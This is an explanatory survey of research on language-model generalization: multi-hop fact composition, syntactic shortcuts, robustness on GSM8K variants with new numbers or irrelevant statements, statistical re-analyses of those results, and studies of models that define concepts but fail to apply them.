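Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled all of a model's training text. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer, a city of work, one friend and one enemy. The training text included five differently worded biographies of each person. They asked the model two-step questions of the form "When was X's friend born?", without naming the friend.

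The researchers divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group, and nobody in one group was a friend or enemy of anyone in the other. The training text contained separate facts about both groups, but it could include sentences combining two facts only for the exposed group. The researchers trained their main model from scratch, using GPT-2 Small, a 2019 design with 124 million parameters.

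When the original training contained no combined sentences, the model almost always failed two-step questions. After fine-tuning on single-fact questions, it answered 97% of those correctly for the held-out group, but only 1% of the two-step questions. Adding two-step questions to the fine-tuning raised the two-step score to 8% for the exposed group but left it at 1% for the held-out group. Versions with 354 million and 774 million parameters did no better on the held-out group.

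The researchers then tried nine kinds of extra training text, and the table shows three. The fine-tuning had not included the exposed people in the test.

| Combined facts in the training text | Exposed people, two-step | Held-out people, two-step | Held-out people, single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Sentences that leave the friend unnamed | 54% | 1% | 75% |
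| Both kinds, as sentences and as database entries | 76% | 1% | 82% |

In the last row, the model knew 82% of the single facts. If it could combine any two facts it knew, it should have correctly answered about 67% of the two-step questions about held-out people (0.82 × 0.82), but it answered 1%. A model with a design like Llama 3 gave the same result.

The exposed group's improvement may not come from reasoning either. A sentence that gives the birthday of X's unnamed friend puts X next to the date, so the model can associate the two directly. Karmim and colleagues likewise conclude that the extra text taught associations tied to particular people instead of a general way of combining facts. But co-occurrence can't fully explain the improvement, because sentences that named the friend did not help on their own. When the friend was named, the model may have associated the date with the friend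 instead of X.

Karmim and colleagues think a model must be exposed to combined facts before it can answer two-step questions without written steps. Their experiment supports this for small models and invented biographies. Real names appear in far more varied text than the invented ones did, which could explain why the models in the 2024 experiments could use a real fact as one of the two steps. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that naturally appear in the same long document could have the same effect as the combined sentences.

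### Sentence patterns tied to a subject area

The cue can also be a sentence's grammatical pattern, which Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same pattern but makes no sense, and a model they tested still answered "France". A model that has learned to associate this pattern with geography may also answer "France" when a question with the same pattern is about food in Paris.

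Shaib and colleagues tested whether models learn such links by planting them in training data. They took facts based on Wikipedia from four areas (places, people, organizations and creative works) and sorted them by relation, such as the country something is in or the genre of a work. Each relation had its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries used sentences like "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The researchers kept the wording vague so that no single word would reveal the subject area. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 examples.

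Each fact kept the pattern of its own relation in the matched test but took a pattern from a different subject area in the mismatched test, so a fact about a country might appear in the kind of sentence used for genres. The researchers also varied the words. The table gives accuracy on both tests, matched first, for the versions of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
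|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Opposites | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

With the training wording, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the pattern was mismatched, and the largest model lost the most. High scores in the row for opposites are also a warning sign, as they were when researchers deleted nouns from inference items. The models kept giving the original answer about 90% of the time after the meaning of the sentence had changed. Random words lowered accuracy to 24% or less even with the matched pattern, so the models needed more than the order of the parts of speech, and the nonsense question about Paris is not typical of them.

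The vague wording makes the size of the drop hard to interpret. "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" could reasonably end in "France", "Europe" or "fashion". In training, the sentence's pattern and fixed wording were the main clue to the kind of answer the researchers wanted, so relying on them was sensible. In the mismatched test, they suggested a different kind of answer, and "France" was no longer the only reasonable completion. The experiment shows that models learn to link sentence patterns with subject areas, but ambiguity may explain some of the lost points.

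Shaib and colleagues also looked for such links in models that they had not trained themselves. They used FlanV2, a collection of instructions that developers use to train models, in which each task has its own set of sentence templates. The procedure has three steps:

- Put each test item into every available template and record which ones lead the model to the right answer.
- Treat those templates as matched to the item and the others as mismatched, leaving out any item that the model gets right with all of them.
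- Reword the templates and compare accuracy between the two groups.

With synonyms, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% on matched items and 48% on mismatched ones in Sentiment140, a test of whether a text is positive or negative. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36% and GPT-4o-mini from 100% to 44%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. On a natural language inference dataset, scores fell from 61% to 46% for OLMo 2 7B, from 44% to 21% for GPT-4o, from 53% to 22% for GPT-4o-mini, and only from 84% to 81% for Llama 4 Maverick.

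These drops are much weaker evidence than the planted experiment, because the procedure sorts items by whether the model got them right. If a template is confusing and the model fails with the original wording, the item counts as mismatched, and the model will probably fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms. Accuracy would then drop even if the model had not linked the pattern to a subject area. The Sentiment140 scores also seem to come from very few cases, since all of Llama 4 Maverick's matched scores are multiples of one sixth and all of GPT-4o-mini's are multiples of one eighth.

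Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on FlanV2. OLMo 2 7B is the only one of the four whose training is known to have included the two datasets. The researchers did not test reasoning models.

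## Arithmetic word problems with new numbers or irrelevant sentences

A school arithmetic problem has no answer options and no fixed set of labels, so a model can hardly get it right by blind guessing. The best-known collection is GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), which OpenAI released in 2021. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, and they require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Here is one of the problems, shortened, with two alterations:

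| Form | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell in total? | 72 |
| New name and numbers | Omar sold 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May. How many did he sell in total? | 36 |
| Irrelevant statement | Natalia sold 48 clips in April, five of them slightly smaller than average, and half as many in May. How many did she sell in total? | 72 |

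A model can fail on the altered forms for at least three reasons. If it has memorized the original answer, it may give 72 for Omar's problem. If it chooses the right steps but makes an arithmetic error, such as failing to carry when adding 48 and 24, it may answer 62. If it treats every number in the text as needed, it may subtract the five small clips and answer 67. This last habit is a shortcut because it works as long as problems contain no irrelevant numbers.

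### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, set a range for each number, and added conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They generated 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models on them, with eight worked solutions in each prompt.

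The problems in a second test, GSM-NoOp, include statements that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

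The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models. All of them are now old.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
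| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem typically lowers accuracy by a few points, while adding irrelevant statements lowers it far more. On GSM-NoOp, which adds such statements, Phi-3-mini scored about 66 points lower than on the full GSM8K test, and o1-preview, which did best, scored 17.5 points lower.

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. This is consistent with memorization, since a model that has memorized the answer 72 will still be right if Natalia is renamed Omar and the numbers stay the same. But it is equally consistent with arithmetic errors, because new numbers require new calculations, which the model may get wrong.

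Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. They suggested that the training problems had contained only necessary information, so models had learned to convert every statement into an operation. For example, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a "discount", whatever the context. Several models did no better after being shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement, although some weaker models improved a lot.

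### Newly written problems

Writing new problems of the same kind is a more direct way to look for memorized answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 problems without help from a language model. The resulting test, GSM1k, matches GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

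The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This suggests that some models had partly memorized the test.

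Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not relied on memorization alone. Zhang and colleagues also note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. They doubt that the company excluded GSM8K from the training data of only that model, and think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

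GSM1k says little about the habit of using every number, because its writers were copying the style of GSM8K.

### What chance alone would produce

The drops in GSM-Symbolic depend on each model's score on just 100 original problems. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, calculated how much such a score would vary by chance. If a model solves each problem with probability p, the standard deviation of its score on n problems is

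√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.88 and n = 100, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the 100 original problems, so its underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%. Its 82.1% on the new versions falls within that range.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also treated the variation in scores across the 50 versions of the test as a sign of fragile reasoning. But Ivanova and colleagues found that the scores varied, if anything, less than the formula predicts.

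They then tested each model separately. With new names and numbers, three of the 25 (Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral 7B model) did significantly worse, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better. When they analyzed models from different families together, they found weak evidence of a general drop. 100 problems are too few to reliably detect a drop of 5 or 6 points in one model's score, so a non-significant result does not mean that the score was unaffected.

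Two of the four significant results probably come from a copying error in the original table. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the original problems, but both are listed at 25.6% on the new versions, with the same standard deviation. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version scored 61% and 74% on the original problems, and both are listed at 74.6% on the new ones. If the repeated figures belong to the instruction-tuned models, Gemma 7B's 24-point drop and Llama 3 8B's 14-point gain are not real.

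In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that most of the drops are not significant under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the names are, so an ideal reasoner's results would not vary. Gemma 2 9B failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved in their original form. That is a weakness, but a model that understands the problems and occasionally makes mistakes would show the same pattern.

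Irrelevant statements lower accuracy by much more than chance could explain. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp, which adds such statements to the problems.

### Larger numbers and arithmetic slips

The new numbers also made some of the sums harder. In one GSM8K problem about toys, a child has 14 bouncy balls, but the template for new versions only allows numbers from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues used separate addition tests to estimate that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points and Llama 3 8B's by 0.8. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell by 5.9 points on the whole test, so larger numbers could explain most of the drop if the other templates are similar.

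Arithmetic slips explain less of the drop for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. At those rates, the chance of solving a four-equation problem without a slip would fall from about 96% to 93%, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that allows for the 50 versions of a problem being related. Eight models had a significant drop, before any correction for testing so many models. These included Llama 3 8B but not the basic version of Gemma 7B, which supports the suspicion of a copying error. They also confirmed that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than those in GSM8K. When they accounted for this, the drop was no longer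 significant for four of the eight models.

They then changed the prompts to look for the causes. In one version, the model writes a short program and a computer does the arithmetic. In another, the model first lists the given quantities and what it has to find. The results differed between models:

- Phi-2's drop remained when the researchers reworded the worked solutions, but disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic. This suggests arithmetic slips.
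- Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when it listed the quantities first, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what.
- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, a model specialized in maths, had a significant drop only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned in training.

These diagnoses are tentative. For five of the eight models, every change of prompt made the drop non-significant, even changes that left the arithmetic to the model, so these five may be sensitive to the format instead. A model can also have more than one weakness. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k, where the answers were no larger than in GSM8K, so arithmetic with larger numbers is probably not its only problem.

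### Were the irrelevant statements irrelevant?

The large drop on GSM-NoOp may have a different explanation, which is that some of the added statements might seem relevant to a sensible reader. Outsiders cannot check the original problems because Apple did not release them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) therefore reports a test with new statements, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote using the three published examples as a guide. GPT-5.5 judged whether each statement was irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 usable problems passed.

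The experimenters tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in March 2026. They reproduced the large drop with all 945 problems, but with the 117 that passed, accuracy fell by only 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was current when the original paper appeared, so improvements in newer models cannot explain why its drop nearly vanished.

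One rejected statement was that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". This plausibly changes the player's total, so adjusting for it is a reasonable reading. In a similar published example from GSM-NoOp, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" gives a reader some reason to leave them out.

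But the filter also removed statements that a careful reader would ignore. One was that bags of some product had held 8 kilograms each the previous season, which should not affect a question about the present. In a problem from GSM-NoOp, Liam buys school supplies, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. It also makes clear that the prices given are current, so he should pay $291, but o1-preview mistakenly took off 10% and answered $261.90.

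The filtered test may therefore contain mainly statements that are easy to ignore. It shows that these three models do not use every number they see, and that the original drops of 17 to 66 points overstate the problem. It does not show that all of the lost points came from ambiguous questions. GPT-5.5 was also a strict judge. It kept 12% of the problems, while a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, would have kept 36%. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. But with only 117 problems, the test could miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points.

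Smaller models can still answer incorrectly when the extra numbers are plainly useless. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes a simple question about a cat and a dog that also includes the probability that the animals have certain weights. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, gave much more attention to the useless text when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. (Attention is the weight a model gives each part of the text as it writes.) This is consistent with the model using the extra numbers, although confusion about the question could also increase attention to them.

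Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems with controlled amounts of irrelevant text. They found that this text affected which steps models chose and also led to errors in their calculations. Training on problems with strong distractions improved performance, even on problems unlike those in the training data. If models learn to use every number because ordinary problems contain no spare ones, we would expect such training to help.

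### New numbers in later models

New numbers still lower the scores of some open models. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (June 2026), Barker, Lakha and colleagues present a test that keeps the numbers small. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, turns each problem into a formula, and a program checks that the formula gives the original answer. The model then generates new values and edits to the text, and the program calculates the new answer. The new numbers in the table at the start of this section, 30 and a fifth, come from the paper's worked example.

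The researchers began with 2,000 GSM8K problems and made new versions from the 1,885 that GPT-OSS had answered correctly. 732 of the new versions passed their checks. The table gives accuracy on those 732 and on the 2,000 original problems.

| Model | 2,000 original problems | 732 new versions | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
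| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |

Barker and colleagues measure every drop from 100%, because GPT-OSS had solved all the source problems. This is misleading for the other two models, which had not necessarily solved them. DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.4 points and Gemma 4 lost 7.2 when measured from their scores on all the originals. Those figures are probably too low, since the problems GPT-OSS solved are likely to be easier than average. The true drops should lie between these figures and the ones measured from 100%.

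The original scores of these two models also look too low. Gemma 2 27B, an older and smaller relative of Gemma 4 31B, scored 89.7% on the GSM8K test in 2024. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that some long answers may have been cut off or unreadable to their program. Such failures would count as wrong answers on both the original and the new problems.

GPT-OSS's 12-point drop is the most credible of the three. Some of it could come from choosing problems the model had solved once, because a model that makes occasional errors would miss a few on a second attempt even if the problems were unchanged. This effect is probably small, because the researchers chose problems the same way from two simpler collections, MAWPS and MultiArith, and GPT-OSS lost only 1.2 points on one and none on the other.

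Faulty rewriting is a more serious possibility. About 95% of the rewritten problems from the simpler collections passed the checks, but only 39% of those from GSM8K did, because a quantity in a longer story may need changing in several places. The checks were mostly automatic, so some faulty problems may have got through. The 12 points are therefore better read as an upper estimate of the effect of new numbers on GPT-OSS.

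Two other tests change the story but keep the original calculation, so a model that had memorized the answer could still give it. One of them, *MathRobust-LV* (2025), gives high-school problems new names and settings. Accuracy fell by 9% to 11% for smaller models, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable. Because the numbers stayed the same, neither memorized answers nor harder arithmetic readily explains the drop. The smaller models seem to have had trouble with the unfamiliar wording.

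*GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that all 14 tested models scored lower when the people, objects and relationships in GSM8K problems were changed. The drops were larger when the researchers combined these changes with those of GSM-Symbolic or a similar test, and the average drop rate reached about 28% in the strictest version. These results do not contradict the small drops that GPT-4o and o1-preview showed with new names and numbers, because new relationships change more of a problem than new names do.

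## Concepts that a model can define but fails to apply

The altered arithmetic problems change the details and keep the task the same. Another kind of test keeps the concept and changes the task. A model that can define a haiku, for example, should also be able to recognize one and write one. (Here, a concept is what the model has to understand, not a misleading cue.)

The text that models learn from contains many definitions of common concepts, so a model might reproduce a definition without being able to apply it. To determine when a correct definition shows that a model has the concept, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the reason exams work for people.

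### Why a few questions are enough for people

An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions that someone could ask about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will make the same mistake with every haiku, so one well-chosen question exposes it. The formal argument has four steps:

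- An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*.
- The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people can have, which are f* and a limited number of misunderstandings.
- A keystone is a minimal set of questions that rules out every misunderstanding in F_h. A person who answers them all correctly must have the interpretation f*.
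- The set F_l contains the interpretations that language models can have. If some of these lie outside F_h, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this last case potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the same name.

Suppose people have only two wrong ideas about haiku, that the middle line has eight syllables and that any three-line poem counts. A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is then a keystone, because only people with the correct idea reject it. Now suppose a model accepts only three-line poems about frogs, because a famous haiku is about one. If the keystone poem isn't about a frog, the model rejects it and passes the test, but it will get other poems wrong. Relying on a cue like the frog is a shortcut, so shortcuts can produce potemkin understanding.

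The argument is valid, but it doesn't show what the keystone is for any real concept. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as the keystone in their main experiment.

### Haiku in four tasks

The experiment covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Models had to define each concept and then use it in three ways. The table shows these tasks for haiku, with poems invented for illustration.

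| Task | What the model has to do | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Explain what a haiku is. | Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables |
| Classify | Is this a haiku? "Cold rain on the roof / the old dog sleeps beside the stove / morning comes slowly" | No, the middle line has eight syllables. |
| Generate | Write a haiku about friendship that starts with a one-syllable word and includes "light". | "You left the light on / so I could find my way home / the soup was still warm" |
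| Edit | Complete this haiku: "Cold rain on the roof / the old dog sleeps by the stove / …" | Any line of five syllables |

A person who believes that a haiku has an eight-syllable line would give a wrong definition, accept the poem about the dog and write haiku that are too long, all because of that one belief. A model with potemkin understanding would define a haiku correctly but still make some of the same mistakes.

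In one published example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

### Failure rates and how to read them

The researchers tested seven models, all now old. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often each model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly, and called this the potemkin rate.

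For classification, where guessing is right half the time, they doubled the error rate, so that 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than chance. A classification rate of 0.55 therefore means about 28% of the answers were wrong. They didn't double the rates for generation and editing, where guessing would rarely succeed. The table gives the error rates for all three tasks without doubling.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
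|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. This objection is fair for classification, but the post also halves the generation and editing rates, which makes those failures look half as common as they were.

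### Checking a model against its own examples

A model might have a wrong but stable idea of a concept, or it might apply the concept inconsistently. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model each of its examples and asked whether it was a true example. This test doesn't need a human grader because it only checks whether the model's answer matches the type of example it was asked to write.

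On average, the models contradicted themselves on 11% of the examples. GPT-4o did so on 32% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 31%, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. (The published scores are again twice as high.)

A contradiction means that the model made a mistake somewhere, but not necessarily that it has two conflicting ideas of the concept. Someone who knows the rules of haiku may write a line that is too long when in a hurry, then notice the mistake on rereading. Agreement doesn't prove understanding either. DeepSeek-R1 almost always agreed with its own examples but misclassified 24% of the examples in the main experiment.

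An automatic procedure extends the idea to any benchmark. A model that has answered an MMLU question correctly writes five new questions about the same concept, answers them, and writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then grades both versions, and any unexpected grade counts as a failure. The models failed about 31% of the time, which the researchers double to 0.62.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the procedure misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own bad answer. But the bound applies to mistakes of any kind. A model might slip in a calculation, or make an "error" so subtle that the answer is still acceptable, without misunderstanding the concept. The doubled figure isn't a lower bound on how often a mistake occurred, since the observed disagreements establish only 31%.

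Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, applied similar checks to 491 concepts and 10 models, including GPT-4o and several newer ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 when judging examples they had deliberately made invalid. GPT-4o was close to perfect on several of these tests, despite its poor result a year earlier, so the results depend heavily on the choice of concepts and prompts.

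The researchers also measured how often the models repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. Models with higher self-agreement repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for scores on medical exam questions. The study included only ten models, so some other difference between them could explain the link. Within a single model, higher agreement on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat self-agreement as a substitute for correct answers.

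### Were the other tasks simply harder?

A model can define a haiku in one familiar sentence, but to write one it must also count syllables. Four of the 12 literary techniques (haiku, Shakespearean sonnet, slant rhyme and anapest) depend on sound or rhythm, which a model has to work out from written text. The game theory tasks could be even harder. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A student who understands the idea could easily fail to construct such a table.

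The results by subject suggest that this matters. These are simple averages of the seven models' error rates:

| Subject | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models did best on game theory when classifying examples and worst on it when generating them, and the reverse was true for psychological biases. This reversal would be odd if the models simply lacked the concepts. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, so the overall editing rate mainly reflects that subject.

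A model can fail even after receiving the rule it needs. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether all the numbers in a list were positive, and told it to check them from left to right and answer "false" if it found a counterexample. The instructions helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew. The model had trouble carrying out a long procedure, and it would be strange to conclude from this that it didn't know what "positive" means.

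Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain why models fail to apply concepts they can define. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, compares questions that need the same knowledge but take different amounts of work to apply it. Even when given this knowledge, eight models scored only 62.7% to 94.3% on the most demanding questions. Adding statements about how to apply it raised every model's score, by 2.9 to 15.3 points. Knowing something and working out how to use it are therefore partly separate problems for these models.

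### Graders and people

Some of the answers marked as errors may reflect mistakes in the answer key. For the psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and a two-to-one vote was enough to decide the label. These are subjective judgments about a stranger's state of mind. DeepSeek-R1 made errors on 9% of the game theory examples and 41% of the posts, which is consistent with some labels being doubtful. The physics re-grading in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) indicates that answer keys can be wrong in more exact subjects too.

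A bigger gap is that the experiment did not test people. The LessWrong post points out that students also memorize definitions without understanding them, but suggests that people would probably still fail less often than the models. If people who define these concepts correctly also often misapply them, then a correct definition does not establish that a person understands the concept, and the models' failures do not show a nonhuman kind of misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept would not make, but they selected those examples to show this.

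The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on later questions. But a concept counted as understood only if the model then got 10 more questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would do that only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so occasional slips could make a competent model appear to lack the concept.

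The experiment shows that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept reliably. It provides much weaker evidence that the models misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not.

### A later test with grid puzzles

The closest later test uses newer models and abstract puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the approach to ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues added five tasks:

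- write a computer program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five pairs follow it
- create a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

On the ordinary task, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of 400 public puzzles, and two other models solved 63% and 73%. The five models passed all five added tasks on only 21% to 58% of these puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles.

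Passing five tasks is harder than passing one, even for a model that understands the rule. If a model passed each task 85% of the time, independently, it would pass all five only 44% of the time. To account for this, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task, and compared giving it five different tasks once each with giving it the same task five times. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials with different tasks and 20.2% of trials with a repeated task. Changing the task raised the failure rate, but repetition alone accounted for most of it, which points to unreliability more than to a missing concept.

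Beger and colleagues also report that models contradicted their own correct programs. When a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. Such low agreement is almost unavoidable, since a correct program and a wrong answer should disagree. It would be more useful to measure how often models with a correct program gave a wrong answer.

The usual gap between defining and applying was partly reversed. On the new puzzles, the programs were correct 6% to 25% of the time, while the models found a suitable input grid 29% to 71%of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a program had to work on hundreds of examples and the backwards task used only one.

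Grammar is another area where models encode more than they can state. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured grammatical knowledge both from the probabilities that models assign to text and by asking them about grammar. In the languages with the most training text, the smallest Gemma 3 base model scored 47 points lower when asked than when measured by probabilities, and the largest scored 7 points lower.

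Newer models can still describe a good action and fail to take it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports this from simulated markets where competitors choose locations. Across 135 judgments, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in about a quarter of cases but carried one out only once. GPT-5-mini described one about as often and carried one out in about 15% of cases.

### Physics concepts drawn as grids

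PhysiCo, a test of 52 high-school physics concepts, has human scores for comparison. It measures whether a model that can describe a concept such as gravity in words also recognizes it in an abstract picture. For gravity, a pair of grids might show a few colored squares before and after they fall to the ground. Other gravity puzzles show orbits or the curved path of a thrown object. The solver sees three pairs of grids and picks the concept from four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

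*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) reports that GPT-4 identified 95.0% of the physics concepts from Wikipedia definitions with the names hidden, and human graders found no factual errors in the descriptions it wrote. GPT-4 did worse on the grids. Annotators drew some grids for the test and took others from existing ARC-AGI puzzles that reminded them of a physics concept.

| | Specially drawn grids | Existing puzzles |
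|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| o3-mini | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o (shown images) | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o1 (shown images) | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4 | 28.2% | 38.3% |

The models might have had trouble reading the grids. The researchers checked 60 pairs, found that GPT-4o correctly described the objects and changes in 86.7% of them, and concluded that the format was not the main obstacle. But each question has three pairs, and at that rate GPT-4o would read all three correctly only about 65% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. It could still answer some questions after misreading a pair, so misreading probably explains only part of the gap with people.

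Practice with grids didn't help much either. GPT-4 did no better after seeing solved examples for other concepts, and fine-tuning on grid tasks left Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B close to chance. These two models were already very weak on the test before fine-tuning, so their failure to improve is weak evidence about how stronger models would respond.

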